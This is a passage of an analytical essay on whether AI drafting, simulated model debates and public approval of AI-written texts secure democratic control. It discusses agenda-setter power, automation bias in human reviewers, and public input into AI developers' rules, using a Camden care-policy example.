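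Even when simulated debates are only a rehearsal, organisers should publish the models and instructions they used, and how many times they ran them. If one debate in ten supports the council's plan, an official who runs twenty has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one that does.

### Who sets up the debate

Democratic control consists of powers over the question, the system, its workings and its output. Whoever arranges a debate between models keeps all of these powers unless they give some away.

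Somebody has to write the question. Two models that argue over whether to cap care costs at £90,000 or £120,000 may examine both figures thoroughly and never mention a service paid for by taxes. (Power over the agenda is a problem for every kind of consultation.)

Somebody also chooses the debaters and how many represent each group. In KITA AI, a language model may propose the stakeholders, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that a stakeholder missed at that stage cannot be recovered later. On one of Flechtner's topics, the five groups of real participants had 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 members, but each group became one agent. Giving each group one agent makes sense for showing the range of opinion, but if the agents voted, one person's view would count as much as the view of fourteen. In a lottery for a citizens' assembly, a rule that residents can check in advance determines who takes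 part and in what numbers.

A debate does give residents more to inspect than a single answer would, because they can read the objections and the replies. But a transcript may not show why an agent changed its position. The agent may have responded to the evidence, drifted away from its assigned role or echoed the other speaker, and the words could be the same in each case. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, propose to make such changes traceable. Their software keeps a record of each argument an agent has received, scores its strength from 0 to 1, and calculates the agent's position with a fixed rule:

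L = sum of ± ln(1 + strength × weight)

position = 2 / (1 + e^−L) − 1

Arguments in favour count as positive and arguments against as negative, and an agent's position runs from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour). Designers set one weight for the arguments an agent starts with and another for those it hears later. Suppose an agent starts with one argument for a cap, of strength 0.8 and weight 1, and then hears two arguments against it, each of strength 0.5. If later arguments have a weight of 0.5, the agent ends at 0.07, slightly in favour. If they have a weight of 1, it ends at −0.11, slightly opposed.

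Letting anyone see this is a real advance, but it also shows that the designer's choice of a weight can decide which side an agent takes. Human behaviour doesn't provide an obviously correct weight. When Yang and colleagues compared the software with records of real discussions, it best predicted people who moved in the direction of the evidence, but many people kept their positions or moved for other reasons.

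The rule for ending the debate can also decide the outcome. A panel like Shu's might split four to three on the first vote and be unanimous one round later, so the organiser can announce a divided panel or a united one by choosing when to stop, without changing any of the debaters. The size of the majority required matters too. In the earlier example, five independent models decide whether the council should pay for a resident's care. If three votes are enough to refuse her, they will wrongly refuse about 16 per cent of the people who qualify and wrongly accept 16 per cent of those who don't. If a refusal takes four votes, wrongful refusals fall to 3 per cent and wrongful acceptances rise to 47 per cent. *State-dependent error correlations* offers a method for choosing the threshold once someone has said how serious each kind of mistake is. Adding more models will not settle how many undeserved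 payments are worth making to spare one person an undeserved refusal, which is a question for councillors and the public.

A panel of residents could hold these powers. It could write the question, decide which interests need a spokesman, judge the debate by cross-examining two models, and reject the result. Debate would then make the panel better informed if the question had a right answer and the residents had time to test what they read. But their control would come from their powers, and they would have it even if they consulted one model or none. A care company could hold the same debate in private to set its fees. Its forecasts might improve, but the people who pay the fees would have no more say than before.

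## Does public approval of what an AI drafts secure democratic control?

Suppose Camden has a language model draft its next care strategy, puts the draft to residents, and 80 per cent approve it. Residents would have used one of the powers that make up democratic control, the power to reject an output. The council could then say that residents had chosen the strategy, but the vote would be weak evidence that they wanted it if they were offered no other draft and disliked the consequences of rejecting this one even more.

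### Four ways to approve a draft

Participants may rate or rank several drafts, as they do with the Habermas Machine, or vote yes or no on a single text. They may have a right to edit the text or to withdraw their contributions to it. Or an official may read the draft and sign it on everyone's behalf.

| Mechanism | What people can refuse | What they can propose |
|---|---|---|
| Rating or ranking | Any one draft, but not all of them | Nothing, unless the drafter responds to criticism |
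| Yes-or-no vote | The whole text | Nothing |
| Editing or withdrawing | A clause, or the use of their own contribution | New wording, if they can edit |
| Sign-off by an official | Nothing, though the official can refuse for them | Nothing, though the official can redraft |

In Gudiño-Rosero's simulation of party deliberation, a mediator model writes every candidate statement. Simulated lawmakers rate how well each statement represents them, the software adopts the one with the highest average rating, and the mediator uses their feedback to write the next set. A lawmaker whose view is missing from the drafts can only give them low ratings, and the next set may be no better. Organisers can easily improve a ranking by adding "none of these" to the list.

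Editing gives people the most power in principle, but it takes work, and few users of Habermolt ever changed what their agents had written. Editors also disagree, and if a homeowner deletes a clause and a tenant restores it, someone has to settle the dispute, usually by a vote. A right to withdraw is narrower. It lets a resident stop the council from counting her among the people the statement represents, but not from adopting the statement.

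### The power of whoever writes the draft

A yes-or-no vote may give voters little control, even though they seem to have the last word. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) explain why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, only an agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, can put a budget to the vote, and the setter wants to spend as much as possible. If voters reject the budget, spending goes to a fallback level already fixed by law.

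Suppose that Camden measures spending on home care on a scale from 0 to 100. Spending is now 20 and will stay there if residents reject the draft. The median voter wants 50, and as many residents want more than that as want less. Assume that everyone prefers the option closer to their own ideal. If the setter proposes 79, the median voter votes yes, because 79 is 29 points from her ideal and 20 is 30 points from it. Everyone who wants to spend more than she does also votes yes. The draft passes, although a majority would have preferred 50, 60 or 70.

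A draft above the fallback wins as long as it stays below this limit:

limit = 2 × median voter's ideal − fallback

| Spending if the draft fails | Highest whole number that wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 20 | 79 |
| 40 | 59 |
| 50 or more | Nothing above the fallback |

The setter can get more when the fallback is worse for voters. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that requiring approval for every pound can therefore leave most voters worse off, because they would lose the whole service by voting no. If Camden could spend 40 without a vote, the most it could get by a vote would be 59, which is much closer to what the median voter wants than 79 is.

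They proposed, but had not yet run, a test using school budgets in Oregon. The law there let each district raise a certain sum each year without a vote, based on what the district had spent in 1916. If the model was right, districts that had spent little in 1916 should have ended up with larger budgets in the 1970s, other things being equal.

The setter's advantage disappears if residents can add options. Somebody proposes 50, which beats 79, 20 and every other number on the scale. *Propose or Vote* (2025) analyses a procedure in which members of a group can make proposals as well as vote on them. The procedure needs only one round of voting to select the Condorcet winner, the option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. The proof assumes that everyone knows how preferences are distributed. Residents of a borough don't know this, but they can still propose what they want.

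### When a model writes every option

Choosing among several drafts gives the public only limited control. If a model offers spending levels of 70, 74, 77 and 79, residents who want to spend less than 70 will sincerely rank 70 first. In the Habermas Machine, according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, participants rank four statements, each the winner of a hidden election among sixteen. They see only four of the 64 statements the model wrote, out of a practically infinite number of possible statements.

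*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) examines how letting people write their opinions freely affects the balance of power. The organiser no longer decides which options people choose from, which is a real gain over a ballot with three boxes. But the model then selects which opinions become options, and nobody can see how, so the power the organiser gives up may pass to the model.

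The comparison with the superintendent fails in one important way, because he wants to spend and a model trained to write statements that people rank highly has no such goal. If the model predicts people's preferences correctly, it should propose spending about 50 without anyone's help. Critics of AI mediation would therefore be wrong to say that such a model exploits voters in Romer and Rosenthal's sense.

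The comparison with the setter still applies to whoever instructs the model. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows every voter's preferences, which no superintendent does. A mediator that has read everyone's opinion and predicts their rankings comes much closer to knowing them. An operator could ask it for the spending level residents would like best (50) or the highest level they would still accept (79), and either draft would pass. The vote would not show which one the operator had asked for, so residents would have to see the instructions.

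Even with honest instructions, residents can't choose an option that the model never writes. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements* proposes a way to make the drafting fair. It treats writing a statement as a series of next-token choices and assesses the result by a standard from social choice, such as how well the statement serves the participant it serves worst. But language models stand in for the participants in these calculations, so the participants still propose nothing themselves. In *Habermolt*, each person's agent reads the statements written so far and adds one based on its user's opinion rather than the centre of the group. This divides the drafting among the agents, at least if they represent their users well. It is simpler to let residents put their own drafts on the ballot.

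### Drafts in several rounds

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that repeated drafting can strengthen the drafter, even though voters can reject a poor text and wait for a better one. In the paper's model, an agenda setter proposes a change, the group votes, and the winning option becomes the fallback for the next round. The setter can choose each proposal after seeing how the last vote went.

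They illustrate this with four policies. In a version for Camden, three residents rank four care plans, and Z is the present one:

| Resident | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Ada | Z, W, X, Y |
| Ben | X, Y, Z, W |
| Cara | Y, Z, W, X |

The drafter likes W best, then X, then Y, then Z. She proposes Y, and it beats Z with the votes of Ben and Cara. She proposes X, and it beats Y with the votes of Ada and Ben. Finally she proposes W, and it beats X with the votes of Ada and Cara. The residents approved every step by a majority and ended up with W, although all three prefer Z to W.

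Foresight doesn't help the voters. In the first round they know that if they keep Z, the drafter will use the two remaining rounds to move them to Y and then X. If they accept Y, she will move them to X and then W. The first vote is therefore a choice between ending at X and ending at W, and two of the three prefer W. Ali and colleagues prove that in problems of this kind the drafter gets her favourite policy given enough rounds, however sophisticated the voters are. Problems that involve dividing money are usually of this kind, and for them three rounds are enough under majority rule.

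The result depends on a deadline, because voters who can reopen the question indefinitely have much more protection. It also depends on the drafter favouring a particular outcome. A mediator that revises a text after criticism has no favoured outcome unless its operator supplies one. Organisers should put the final draft to a last vote against the original position. W would have lost that vote by three to nil. The Habermas Machine has a limited safeguard of this sort, since participants finish by choosing between the best revision and the best first draft.

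### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

An official who signs off a model's drafts is supposed to notice what the public can't. But people tend to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, and this tendency can be strong even in experts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that the researchers attributed to an AI system. The least experienced radiologists got about 80 per cent of the scans right when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

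In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more of the wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. Paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it, so if a mention of AI discourages sceptics from taking part in an assembly, it may lose some of the people best able to catch errors.

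Weak scrutiny may be a problem with advice in general more than with machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. If a council replaces a trusted consultant with a model, the advice may therefore get about as much scrutiny as before, which could be very little.

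None of these studies involved group statements, and a statement may be harder to check. A radiologist has the scan in front of her, but an official reading a fluent summary has to go back to the comments to find out what it leaves out. Organisers could measure how well the official does this by planting known mistakes. If they put 20 flawed summaries among 400 and she stops eight of them, then a summary she signs has passed a check that catches roughly 40 per cent of such flaws.

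Under the European Union's AI Act, providers must design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

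The listed uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits and influencing how people vote in elections or referendums. Drafting a statement for a consultation is probably neither, and the act doesn't cover a British council's dealings with its own residents. The duty requires that a competent person be able to reject an output, but a company can comply without showing that she ever does. In 2022, the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on the human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable.

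### Letting the public write a model's rules

Approving outputs one at a time is slow, and the same fault may return in the next draft. The public could instead help decide how the model behaves in general. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants used Polis to propose rules and vote on them, contributing 1,127 statements and casting more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles used in training. About half of its ideas matched those in the constitution the company had written itself.

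This let the public propose statements, which a vote on a finished text would not have done, but it did not give them the final decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* reports that Anthropic removed duplicates, altered the statements slightly and used them to train a research model. The company also used one clause in training a model that it released.

Other developers have asked for public input. OpenAI paid outside teams to experiment with democratic methods, and in August 2025 it reported asking about 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its published rules and adopted some of the changes suggested by the comparison. Meta has held Community Forums, in which a sample of the public discusses questions about AI and advises the company.

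*Democratic AI is Possible* offers a scale for comparing such efforts, called the Democracy Levels. The scale, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, measures how much power a company or government has handed over on a given subject.

| Level | What the public's decision does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the company, which picks the question and interprets the answer |
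| 2 | Takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Binds the company, if it is lawful and feasible |
| 4 | Binds the company, which must also start the process whenever agreed conditions arise |
| 5 | Also settles when and how the public decides |

Anthropic's experiment arguably reached level 1. It could have reached level 2 if the company had announced beforehand how it would edit the public's rules and on what grounds it would refuse them, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt them. Meta's Community Forums are also at level 1. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, reaches level 4 for individual posts because its rulings are binding and happen regularly. But its advice on general policy is only at level 1, and the company did not design the board to represent the public. Neither of Meta's bodies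 therefore lets a representative public bind the company. (Two of the people who devised the scale worked for Meta, though their ratings hardly flatter it.)

A higher level isn't always better. *Democratic AI is Possible* warns that binding a company to the decision of a badly informed or unrepresentative group can do harm. It therefore also considers whether participants heard the evidence, had time to deliberate and could resist manipulation. According to the paper, the case for handing over power is strongest where a decision has large effects on outsiders who can't reasonably avoid them.

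The levels also don't remove the agenda problem. At level 3, a company could ask the public to choose between spending 20 and spending 79, and faithfully carry out the result. The company would still get 79, even though it had bound itself completely to the public's choice. The public also controls how and when it gets to decide only at level 5.

Companies have reasons to stop well short of that. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) argues that developers should create the technology together with the public. Rose, who works on AI at IBM but writes in a personal capacity, expects this to "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". He may be right, and public input that makes a product more popular can still improve it. But a company can ease anxiety and boost adoption with level 1.

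### A deployed system as a voting rule

A promise to listen is hard to verify, so it would help to have a test of whether people's preferences affect what a system does. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose treating a deployed system as a rule that turns preferences into outcomes:

Y = f(X, P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ)

X is a request to the system, each P is what one person or group has said they want from it, and Y is the answer. If residents ask how to pay for care, that question is X, and the Ps might include "mention the deferred payment scheme" from a tenants' group and "explain the appeal process" from a charity. For any fixed request, f works as a voting rule, so researchers can examine it with the standards they apply to voting rules.

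One standard, participation, is that nobody should get a worse answer by stating a preference than by keeping quiet. Another, unanimity, is that the system should not give an answer if everyone prefers a particular alternative. The familiar requirement that a rule treat everyone alike is less useful here, because a system that ignores everybody meets it. Bachmann and colleagues say that most current systems do ignore everybody, and compare this to a dictatorship in which not even the dictator has a vote.

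A language model will sometimes fail to meet these standards, but an auditor can count how often. The easiest test is to generate each answer twice, with and without the residents' stated preferences, and ask residents which they like better. Unlike a satisfaction survey, this directly measures the influence of their preferences. If residents prefer the answers generated without their preferences, the consultation has made the answers worse.

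Bachmann and colleagues also list the points in a system's development where the public could decide something, including whether to build it, what data to use, what to train it for and whether to release it. The public could vote yes or no on building it, but they could then only accept or reject a proposal, as with the take-it-or-leave-it draft. Bachmann and colleagues are more interested in letting people set conditions. Suppose five residents say what share of the submissions a summary may misreport before the council must stop using the program, and answer 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 per cent. The median is 3. If the last resident exaggerates to 100, the average rises from 6.2 to 22.2 per cent, but the median is still 3. Using the median lets residents propose a limit and makes it hard for any one of them to distort the result.

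They admit that developers could cite technical necessity to overrule the public on matters such as the network's design. They also do not say exactly who the stakeholders are. Because they neither propose nor test a particular procedure, their framework has not bound anyone.

| Effort | Did the public's choice bind anyone? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution | No, though one clause reached a released model |
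| OpenAI's survey on its rules | No, OpenAI decided which changes to adopt |
| Meta's Community Forums | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Its rulings on posts bind Meta, but the board does not represent the public |
| Bachmann and colleagues' framework | No, it is a theory |

### Who owns the rule

Bachmann and colleagues exclude the company that controls the system from their list of stakeholders because it decides what f is. Residents could test a model for a year and approve it by a large majority, and the company could then replace it with a new version they hadn't approved.

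Private ownership doesn't always threaten democratic control. Few people object to private firms printing ballot papers, because anyone can read a ballot paper and the council can hire another printer. A rented language model is harder to inspect and may be harder to replace. A council can reduce its dependence by requiring a fixed version in the contract, or by running a model with public weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) on its own computers, where no supplier can alter it. It should also ask residents again when it uses an approved model for a new purpose. Bachmann and colleagues would require separate authorisation for each use, since people may accept a program for sorting comments but object to the same program assessing their needs.

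Public ownership would help limit the supplier's influence but not the council's, because the council would still write the question and the prompt. A public servant can also control the agenda, as Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent did.

### Sums that residents can check

Organisers could also avoid language models for the steps that matter most. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) argues that people should be able to repeat the calculation behind a democratic decision. He would rather use a simpler algorithm that gives an approximate result than a language model that gives a better one, except where decisions are frequent and little is at stake.

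One such job is choosing which of the participants' proposals to show everyone. Suppose ten residents make four proposals, and the screen has room for three.

| Proposal | Residents who approve |
|---|---|
| A | 1 to 7 |
| B | 1 to 6 |
| C | 8 and 9 |
| D | 10 |

Grossi describes two ways to score a selection. Coverage counts the residents who approve of at least one proposal in it. For each resident, harmonic scoring adds 1 point for the first proposal in the selection that she approves of, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on.

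| Selection | Coverage | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 | 12 |
| A, C, D | 10 | 10 |

Coverage selects A, C and D, so everyone sees something they support. Harmonic scoring selects A, B and C, because six people who share two ideas count for more than one person with a different idea. Resident 10 may be annoyed if the council uses harmonic scoring, but she can redo the sum in two minutes and argue that it should have used coverage. If a language model had left her proposal out, she wouldn't know what to argue against.

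Grossi goes a little too far when he says that nobody can feasibly replicate a language model's computation. An auditor with a copy of an open model and the right settings can often run it again and get the same text. But resident 10 needs to know why the model dropped her idea, and she would not learn that from a rerun.

A simple algorithm can still be a bad one. Grossi points out that Polis fills in missing votes with the average vote on that statement, which attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Grossi also notes that the method Polis uses to map opinion was not designed for yes-or-no data. Critics can raise these faults because Polis's methods are public. Even a simple method doesn't help if outsiders can't get it explained, which was Camden's difficulty with the consensus algorithm.

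A greater drawback is that these rules count approvals, not reasons, and can't produce a text that combines a homeowner's worry with a tenant's. An assembly might therefore use a model to translate or suggest wording, but let residents vote on which texts go forward, with a published formula to count the votes. Grossi accepts that language models can be very useful for work such as translation, but with some loss of legitimacy that organisers should weigh each time.

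### Parties and officials write drafts too

Much of this applies to people as well as to models. Party leaders decide what goes into a manifesto, and voters can't remove individual policies from it. Ali and colleagues cite research finding that committee chairs in the US Congress have disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with power over procedure. Camden's staff had the same kind of power when they merged the panel's proposals. Romer and Rosenthal note that controlled agendas also have advantages. They probably save time and effort, and they always produce a decision, whereas open competition between proposals can cycle without reaching one.

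An objection to AI drafting that rests only on agenda power would also rule out most of representative government. But a political party has rivals who publish their own manifestos and search its drafts for tricks, and voters know roughly what it wants. A model's omissions would recur in every council that used it, and no opponent would gain by pointing them out.

Models could also weaken agenda power. Agenda setters have a monopoly partly because alternatives are expensive to produce. A tenants' association can't usually afford to hire someone to write a costed care plan, but a language model could help it prepare one in an afternoon. That plan would compete with the council's draft only if the council put it on the ballot. The council couldn't include every plan, because 500 of them would be as unreadable as the original comments, and if a model chose among them, it would become the agenda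 setter again. A rule such as "any plan with 100 signatures" would keep the list short, and residents could count the signatures themselves.
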